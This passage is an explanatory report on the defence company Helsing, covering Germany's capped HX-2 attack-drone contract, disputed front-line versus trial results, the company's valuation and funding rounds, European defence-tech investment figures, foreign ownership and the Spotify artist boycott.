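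The defence ministry had wanted the option to buy far more under a framework contract, which sets terms and a ceiling for later orders without committing the buyer to the full sum. According to DroneXL (2026), the Financial Times saw procurement papers that set the ceiling at €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark. The committee cut each ceiling to €1 billion and required its renewed approval for further purchases. Großwald and Sacra say the cap covers everything bought from one manufacturer, while Defense News describes €1 billion in options on top of the initial €268 million.

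Even the initial amount was conditional. Lawmakers added reporting duties and clauses that let the government cancel if a drone failed its qualification, the tests of whether it meets the military's requirements. In mid-November 2026 the HX-2 completed the part of those tests that uses live warheads against hard targets, which Stark's Virtus had completed in August. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that firm orders still covered only the drones needed for qualification, because parliament had barred the ministry from buying the rest before the tests were complete. Germany was therefore probably bound to pay Helsing well below €268 million.

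The procurement office nevertheless expected initial deliveries and troop training to begin before the end of 2026 (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). That would be slightly earlier than the February plan's date of early 2027.

### Results from Ukraine and from German trials

The strongest evidence against the HX-2 is a presentation that a unit of the German defence ministry prepared in November 2025. Bloomberg obtained it and spoke to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones performed. According to Kyiv Post's summary of Bloomberg's report, only 25 percent of the HX-2s launched in a front-line test by a Ukrainian regiment. The drones also lacked the parts needed for three promised AI functions: finding targets, navigating in mid-flight and steering the final approach. Helsing had delivered about half of the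 4,000 HF-1s, and some 40 percent of those delivered were still in storage.

Helsing denied the high failure rate at take-off and said it did not know of the presentation. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leaders had neither reviewed nor approved it. According to Chomsky, in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, Bloomberg's sources said Ukraine had paused further orders, whereas Helsing said Ukraine was expanding them.

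German trials had gone much better. Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* reports that in December 2025 Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, put the hit probability at over 90 percent. Both results can be true, because a test range in Germany does not reproduce Russian jamming or conditions at the front, and Breuer's figure may leave out drones that never took off.

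A DW reporter later watched a crew near Pokrovsk use the HX-2 (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The motor failed to start on the first attempt. The second launch worked, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew gave up. On its next mission, without the reporter, the crew hit a truck. A sergeant in the unit said the HF-1 had also performed badly at first but, after improvements, hit more than half of its targets in the area. One crew's experience cannot establish a hit rate, but it supports Helsing's argument that early faults can be fixed.

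Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front to allow a basic assessment of how they perform in war. This is hard to reconcile with its January statement that it was delivering several hundred a month to Ukraine. Deliveries bring in revenue, but they are poor evidence that soldiers want to use the product and will ask for more.

### Was the price justified?

One reason for scepticism is that Helsing's valuation is high relative to its revenue. If a mature defence company is worth 20 times its annual profit, Helsing would need to earn €600 million a year to be worth €12 billion. At its target margin of 40 to 50 percent, that would require €1.2 to €1.5 billion in annual revenue. At the 5 to 10 percent typical of traditional contracts, it would require €6 to €12 billion. The valuation depends heavily on whether Helsing can keep software-like margins while selling drones, and governments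 with several suppliers have good reason to push prices down.

Germany is deliberately creating such competition. The arms maker Rheinmetall missed the first contracts because it had no working demonstrator, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by DroneXL. It was still due to receive the same spending plan as the two start-ups. Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat on the budget committee, told Defense News that having three manufacturers would let the state direct later funding to the best products.

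Helsing also depends on very few buyers, fewer than its customer list suggests. The German government pays for its own drones, the upgrade of its Eurofighters and the HX-2s that go to Ukraine, so a change of policy in Berlin could affect all three at once. The procurement office announced in *Softwarekern in staatlicher Hand* (2026) that it had taken over MissionOSBw, core software for future combat aircraft, from Helsing in November 2026. State control of this software may make it easier to give later work to other companies.

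Investors argue that past revenue is a poor guide to a market that has only just opened. Contrary Research reports that European military spending grew 10 percent in a single year and that 32 percent of it went to research and procurement, more than double the share a decade earlier. In the investors' view, a company has to build a working weapon before governments will order it, so orders always follow investment. When Helsing launched the HX-2, Torsten Reil and his colleagues expected demand for thousands of such drones in Ukraine and along Europe's border with Russia, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones For Europe* (2024).

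Later events support the investors' decision to fund development before contracts were in place. In 2026 German lawmakers, who had long been wary of arming drones at all, approved contracts for two start-ups that had developed armed drones with private money. Rheinmetall's delay shows that having a working product early had some value.

The same orders support the price much less. If Helsing received the full €1 billion under the German cap by 2029, when the framework ends, its revenue from it would be about €250 million a year, a fifth or a sixth of the revenue needed in the example above. The Eurofighter contract adds at least €33 million a year. At the German price per drone, the first factory could bring in about €750 million a year at full capacity, so revenue on the necessary scale is possible. But Helsing would need large further orders from Ukraine or other countries, and would have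 to sell other products too.

Investors put another $1.8 billion into Helsing in July 2026, at a valuation of $18 billion, without waiting for those orders and four months before the HX-2 completed its live-warhead trials in Germany.

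## What the rounds show about European defence-tech investment

European defence start-ups raised about twelve times as much venture capital in the first nine months of 2026 as in the whole of 2021. Helsing raised a large part of that money, but its exact share depends on which companies count as defence companies.

### Two counts of the sector

Dealroom, a company that tracks start-ups, and the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund financed by 24 NATO countries, publish a broad count of European defence-tech investment. The 2025 edition of their report *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* gives a record $5.2 billion for 2024, and the 2026 edition gives $8.7 billion for 2025. The count includes drones and military AI, but also quantum computers, AI chips, nuclear fusion, batteries, water treatment and drug discovery. In 2025 the quantum-computing company Quantinuum raised $800 million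 and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million. Helsing's Series D was the only round between them in size.

Other broad labels have the same problem. *Europe's Defense Tech Boom* (Atanasova, 2026) describes a report on "Tough Tech" in ten countries from Finland to Bulgaria. Space and quantum companies received 84 percent of the funding there in 2026, while drones, ground robots, advanced materials and military command systems together received 2 percent.

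Dealroom and the news site Resilience Media also publish a narrower count of defence start-ups. Ruitenberg (2026), in *European defense startups to raise record $10.5 billion in 2026, Dealroom forecasts*, reports $2.6 billion for 2025 and $7.4 billion for 2026 up to 20 September. Nexithon Technologies' *Europe’s $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026) gives the figures for earlier years. The table converts Helsing's rounds into dollars at roughly the exchange rates of the time.

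| Year | Broad count | Narrow count | Helsing's round | Helsing's share of broad count | Helsing's share of narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not available | $0.6bn | $0.12bn | Not known | 19% |
| 2024 | $5.2bn | $1.2bn | $0.49bn | 9% | 41% |
| 2025 | $8.7bn | $2.6bn | $0.70bn | 8% | 27% |
| 2026, to 20 September | Not available | $7.4bn | $1.80bn | Not known | 24% |

Helsing therefore accounted for a small share of the broad category but dominated the narrow one. The narrow count describes its market better, but Dealroom has revised it sharply upward. In July 2025 The Next Web (2025) cited a Dealroom total of $605 million for 2024, of which Helsing's Series C would have made up about four fifths. Two months later Resilience Media's *European defence tech funding surges* (2025) put the 2024 total at $1 billion, and the figure has since risen to $1.2 billion.

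Another tracker, Tech.eu's *Defence funding in 2026* (2026), gives far lower totals, with only €199 million for all of 2025, a third of what Helsing alone raised that June. It must classify Helsing under another heading, perhaps AI.

### Growth without the largest rounds

Excluding Helsing barely changes the trend. The broad total grew 55 percent in 2025, or about 57 percent without Helsing. The 55 percent figure implies that Dealroom had by then raised its 2024 total to about $5.6 billion. On the narrow count, funding for all other companies rose from about $0.7 billion to $1.9 billion, faster than the total.

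On the broad count, all of the growth in 2025 came from rounds of $100 million or more, which roughly tripled to $4.7 billion. Funding from rounds between $15 million and $100 million fell 13 percent, and funding from smaller rounds fell 10 percent, taking their combined total from about $4.4 billion to $3.9 billion. Some of that drop may disappear, because Dealroom often learns of small rounds late. Its correction to the 2024 total was almost as large as the drop.

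Defence start-ups raised €946 million in the first half of 2025, 26 percent more than a year earlier, according to Sifted data republished by BeBeez. Without Helsing's €600 million, funding would have fallen by more than half. The number of deals rose 54 percent to 36, of which 31 were early-stage. Investors were backing more companies, but mostly with small sums, as the 35 deals other than Helsing's averaged about €10 million.

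By 2026 the growth had probably spread. Nexithon Technologies reports that funding in rounds of $15 million to $100 million had already doubled since 2025, to a record. "Mega rounds" still made up more than 85 percent of that year's European total, according to Ruitenberg. Nexithon Technologies attributes this share to seven rounds of over $1 billion each, but only three of the seven companies are European: Helsing, Quantum Systems and the Finnish satellite operator ICEYE. Even if ICEYE had raised all of Finland's $1.2 billion, the three would account for only 57 percent of the European total. Dealroom normally calls any round of $100 million or more a mega round. By that definition, all smaller rounds together came to less than $1.1 billion.

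### Why investors stayed away, and what changed

The venture firms that turned Helsing's founders down in early 2021 were often barred from investing in weapons. The pension funds, insurers and public bodies that supply a venture fund's money can prohibit certain investments in its contract, and these commonly included weapons, along with tobacco and gambling. The European Investment Fund, a public body that finances many of Europe's venture funds, also excluded weapons. Ek was investing his own fortune through Prima Materia, so he presumably had no such restrictions, which helps explain why the Series A came almost entirely from him.

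Investors also had commercial reasons to stay away. A venture fund usually has about ten years to return its backers' money, and a defence ministry could spend much of that time moving from a first study to an order. A start-up can sell to only one army in each country. The fund must also eventually sell its shares, and few arms makers are large enough to buy a successful start-up.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine weakened the ethical objection, because investors could now present arming a democracy as responsible. It also enlarged the market. Three days after it began, Germany announced a €100 billion special fund for its armed forces. The European Investment Bank, which controls the European Investment Fund, relaxed its rules more slowly. Until May 2024 it financed technology with both civilian and military uses only if most of the expected revenue was civilian. In 2025 it opened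 its lending to purely military projects, though still not to weapons or ammunition.

American policy was a second reason to invest in European defence. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine for about a week and withheld intelligence. In June the NATO countries agreed to raise spending on defence and security to 5 percent of their economic output by 2035. Helsing announced its Series D between the two events.

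Accel, a venture firm that invested early in Facebook, is an example of how mainstream funds entered the market. Its first defence deal appears to have been Helsing's Series C in July 2024. By then Helsing had work on two combat-aircraft programmes and General Catalyst had already led one of its rounds, so others had taken the earliest risk. Accel has continued to invest in the sector, and Nexithon Technologies lists it among the most active American investors in European defence in 2025 and 2026.

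Specialist defence funds have also appeared. They took part in 34 percent of European defence rounds in 2025, nearly double their 2024 share. In June 2026 the venture firms AVP and Earlybird launched a €500 million fund for defence and dual-use start-ups, according to *AVP and Earlybird launch €500M European defence fund* (Dina, 2026).

The change has gone further among venture investors than among banks and armies. In November 2025 the NATO Innovation Fund (2025) was still asking banks to shorten their exclusion lists, hire people who understood the sector and speed up their checks. FW.MEDIA's *DEFENSE* (2026) reports that EU countries bought €115 billion of military equipment in 2025, but each still ordered according to its own doctrine, procedures and industrial interests. Investors, however, had valued Helsing and its rivals as if they would sell to the whole continent.

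### The rivals' rounds

Tekever, a Portuguese maker of surveillance drones, was among the first European rivals to reach a valuation of over £1 billion, in May 2025. It had raised much less than Helsing. Resilience Media counted Tekever's €70 million round among the large deals of 2025, although Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund date what looks like the same round to November 2024.

Quantum Systems, which makes reconnaissance drones near Munich, raised a total of €340 million in May and November 2025. In July 2026 it raised another $1.2 billion, and its valuation roughly doubled to about $8 billion. The American investment firm Blackstone and the aircraft maker Airbus led the round (Dina, 2026, *Quantum Systems raises $1.2bn at an $8bn valuation*). Stark, Helsing's competitor for the German strike-drone order, raised €500 million in June 2026.

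Large rounds continued in the autumn. Großwald's *Hypersonica Raises a EUR 100 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and General Catalyst, both Helsing shareholders, led a round for a company that wants to field hypersonic missiles by 2029. Later in November the defence company UFORCE raised $700 million, according to Tech.eu's *Defencetech UFORCE raises $700M, EIC Scaling Club companies raise €4B* (2026).

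These deals make it less likely that Helsing's valuation was one investor's mistake. Blackstone and Airbus had no earlier investment in Helsing to defend when they paid a high price for shares in Quantum Systems. But investors can all overvalue companies at the same time, particularly when each bases its price on the last deal. Several firms also hold shares in more than one of these companies, so their decisions are not fully independent.

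Helsing's rounds are good evidence of when large investors became willing to finance weapons and what they would pay for the company they thought most likely to win, but not of how easily an ordinary defence start-up can raise money. Defence companies in Munich raised $3 billion in 2026 up to 20 September, and the rounds of Helsing and Quantum Systems add up to the same figure. Rounding may hide some smaller deals, but the city's dozens of other defence start-ups shared very little.

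Funding rounds don't show whether investors will get their money back. Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund found a record number of takeovers in their broad category in 2025 but no stock-market listings. Nexithon Technologies counts 21 exits, meaning sales and listings, across NATO and allied countries in 2025, against an average of eight a year from 2021 to 2024. These figures contradict its claim that the current period is the worst drought of exits in the sector's history. Large exits are still rare in Europe, which had only one of the ten largest in defence tech, the 2021 listing of the British encryption company Arqit.

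### The Series E

The press first reported Helsing's fifth round in May 2026, at $1.2 billion and a valuation of $18 billion. When Helsing announced the round on 13 July, the amount had grown to $1.8 billion at the same valuation. The American investment firm Dragoneer led the round and Lightspeed co-led it, according to The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation* (2026). The other investors included Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase, the Canada Pension Plan's investment board, Iconiq, Disruptive, StepStone, General Catalyst and Plural.

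The Series E brought in about €1.58 billion at the July exchange rate, more than the previous four rounds together, but the share price rose less than in any earlier round. Coulter (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed*, converts the 2025 valuation of €12 billion to $13.7 billion. The pre-money valuation of the Series E was $16.2 billion, so the share price had risen by 13 to 18 percent in a year, depending on whether the 2025 figure includes the money raised in that round. The share price had at least doubled in each of the previous two rounds.

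Helsing said that demand for the shares "significantly exceeded" what it had to sell. The round grew by $600 million, and if $18 billion was the post-money valuation both before and after the increase, the buyers paid 3.6 percent less per share. The Next Web took the increase as proof of strong demand, but put it at half a billion dollars and wrote that investors had not paid more per share. A company with too many buyers can normally raise its price. Helsing may have preferred more cash for its factories, or the buyers may have refused to pay more, but only the company and its investors know how much demand there was.

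The announcement described the spending only as developing new AI platforms and integrating them into partner countries' forces. Coulter mentions one specific project, a factory in Plymouth for underwater surveillance gliders, which is part of a £350 million investment in Britain.

Days before the round, Bloomberg reported, Helsing had replaced some employees' share options with virtual ones, which pay out money tied to the share price but never make the holder an owner. Employees pay income tax on these payments, and some took legal advice. The Next Web connects the switch with Helsing's recent change to an SE and expects a stock-market listing next, though Helsing has not announced one.

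### American money and European control

Helsing offers European governments military technology that does not depend on the United States, but one American firm led its Series B and Series C, and another led its Series E. Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion* lists mostly American investors in that last round, along with the Canadian pension fund. This is typical of European defence tech, where American investors supplied 47 percent of funding in 2026, up from 12 percent in 2020, according to Nexithon Technologies.

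Helsing nevertheless describes itself as "predominantly European-owned", and the figures support this. It sold only a small part of the company in each round, and the founders and Prima Materia kept most of their existing shares. Torsten Reil said in May 2026 that Europeans owned about 80 percent, which fits the January 2025 shareholder list, where Accel and the American investors held about 19 percent. The Series E then created new shares equal to 10 percent of the company. If Reil's figure was from before the round and every buyer was non-European, the European share would have fallen to about 72 percent.

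A majority of the votes matters because shareholders elect an SE's board by simple majority. The investors who led the Series E did not get a board seat. The board still consists of the three founders plus Ek, Enders, the retired French general Denis Mercier and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who is German but works for General Catalyst. Foreign minority owners cannot appoint the management, decide which countries Helsing supplies or order it to hand over its software. Arms exports from Germany also need a government licence, and the government can review large foreign purchases of shares.

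Minority owners can still block some decisions. German company law generally requires three quarters of the votes cast to change an SE's articles or issue new shares, so holders of more than a quarter can block either. The foreign investors hold 28 percent and could block these decisions if they all voted together. They compete with one another and have different interests, so a joint veto is unlikely in ordinary times. Investors also often negotiate private rights, such as a veto over a sale of the company or access to its accounts. Helsing has not published any such agreements.

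Helsing's need for capital gives American investors a less formal influence. If the company needs another large round and only American funds can provide that much, their views on products and timing will matter more than their votes. This influence has limits too, because Helsing could raise money from European governments, banks or stock markets, though on worse terms.

Ownership is only one test of sovereignty. Under rules known as ITAR, the United States can restrict the re-export of weapons that contain certain American parts, whoever owns the manufacturer. Hypersonica has two American lead investors but advertises its planned missiles as free of ITAR. A European-owned company that relied on American chips or cloud services could be more exposed to US pressure than Hypersonica. Coulter reports that Helsing has no contracts with the US government, which removes one source of pressure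 but does not show where its components come from.

### The boycotts of Spotify

Some musicians object to who funds Helsing more than to which country the money comes from. After the Series A in November 2021, artists and listeners called for a boycott of Spotify, and the Munich producer Skee Mask took his music off the service. The protest grew after the Series D. The American band Deerhoof left in the summer of 2025, saying it did not want its music to kill people. Xiu Xiu and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard followed, and in September Massive Attack asked its label to remove its songs.

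The musicians argued that their work had made Ek rich and that he was now using that wealth to build weapons. Spotify did not invest in Helsing, but part of the complaint still stands because much of Ek's fortune consists of Spotify shares. Many of the artists had also long objected to Spotify's low royalties.

Ek told the Financial Times in June 2025 that he expected criticism but was not concerned about it, and that he was fully convinced the investment was right for Europe. Helsing responded that its technology is used to deter attacks on European countries and defend Ukraine.

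Some supporters of the boycott also claimed that Israel was using Helsing's technology in Gaza. Helsing denied this and said that Ukraine was the only war zone where its systems were in use. Spotify also said that Helsing was not involved in Gaza. No known contract or delivery supports the claim, and Coulter lists only the governments of Germany, Estonia, Britain and Ukraine as Helsing's partners. The confusion may have grown because Massive Attack left Spotify when it joined a separate campaign to withdraw music from Israel.

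The wider objection to private money in weapons remains even after the claim about Israel is corrected. Investors who need a return have an interest in larger arms sales, and a weapon they finance in advance exists before any parliament has debated whether to buy it. Defenders of the model can reply that investors bear the loss if the weapon fails, and that elected governments still decide whether to order it and where it may be exported. German lawmakers used that power in February 2026 when they cut the ceiling on Helsing's drone contract.

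The boycott has had no visible effect on Helsing's finances. Ten months after Massive Attack's request, the company closed its largest round, and most of the named investors came from outside Ek's circle.
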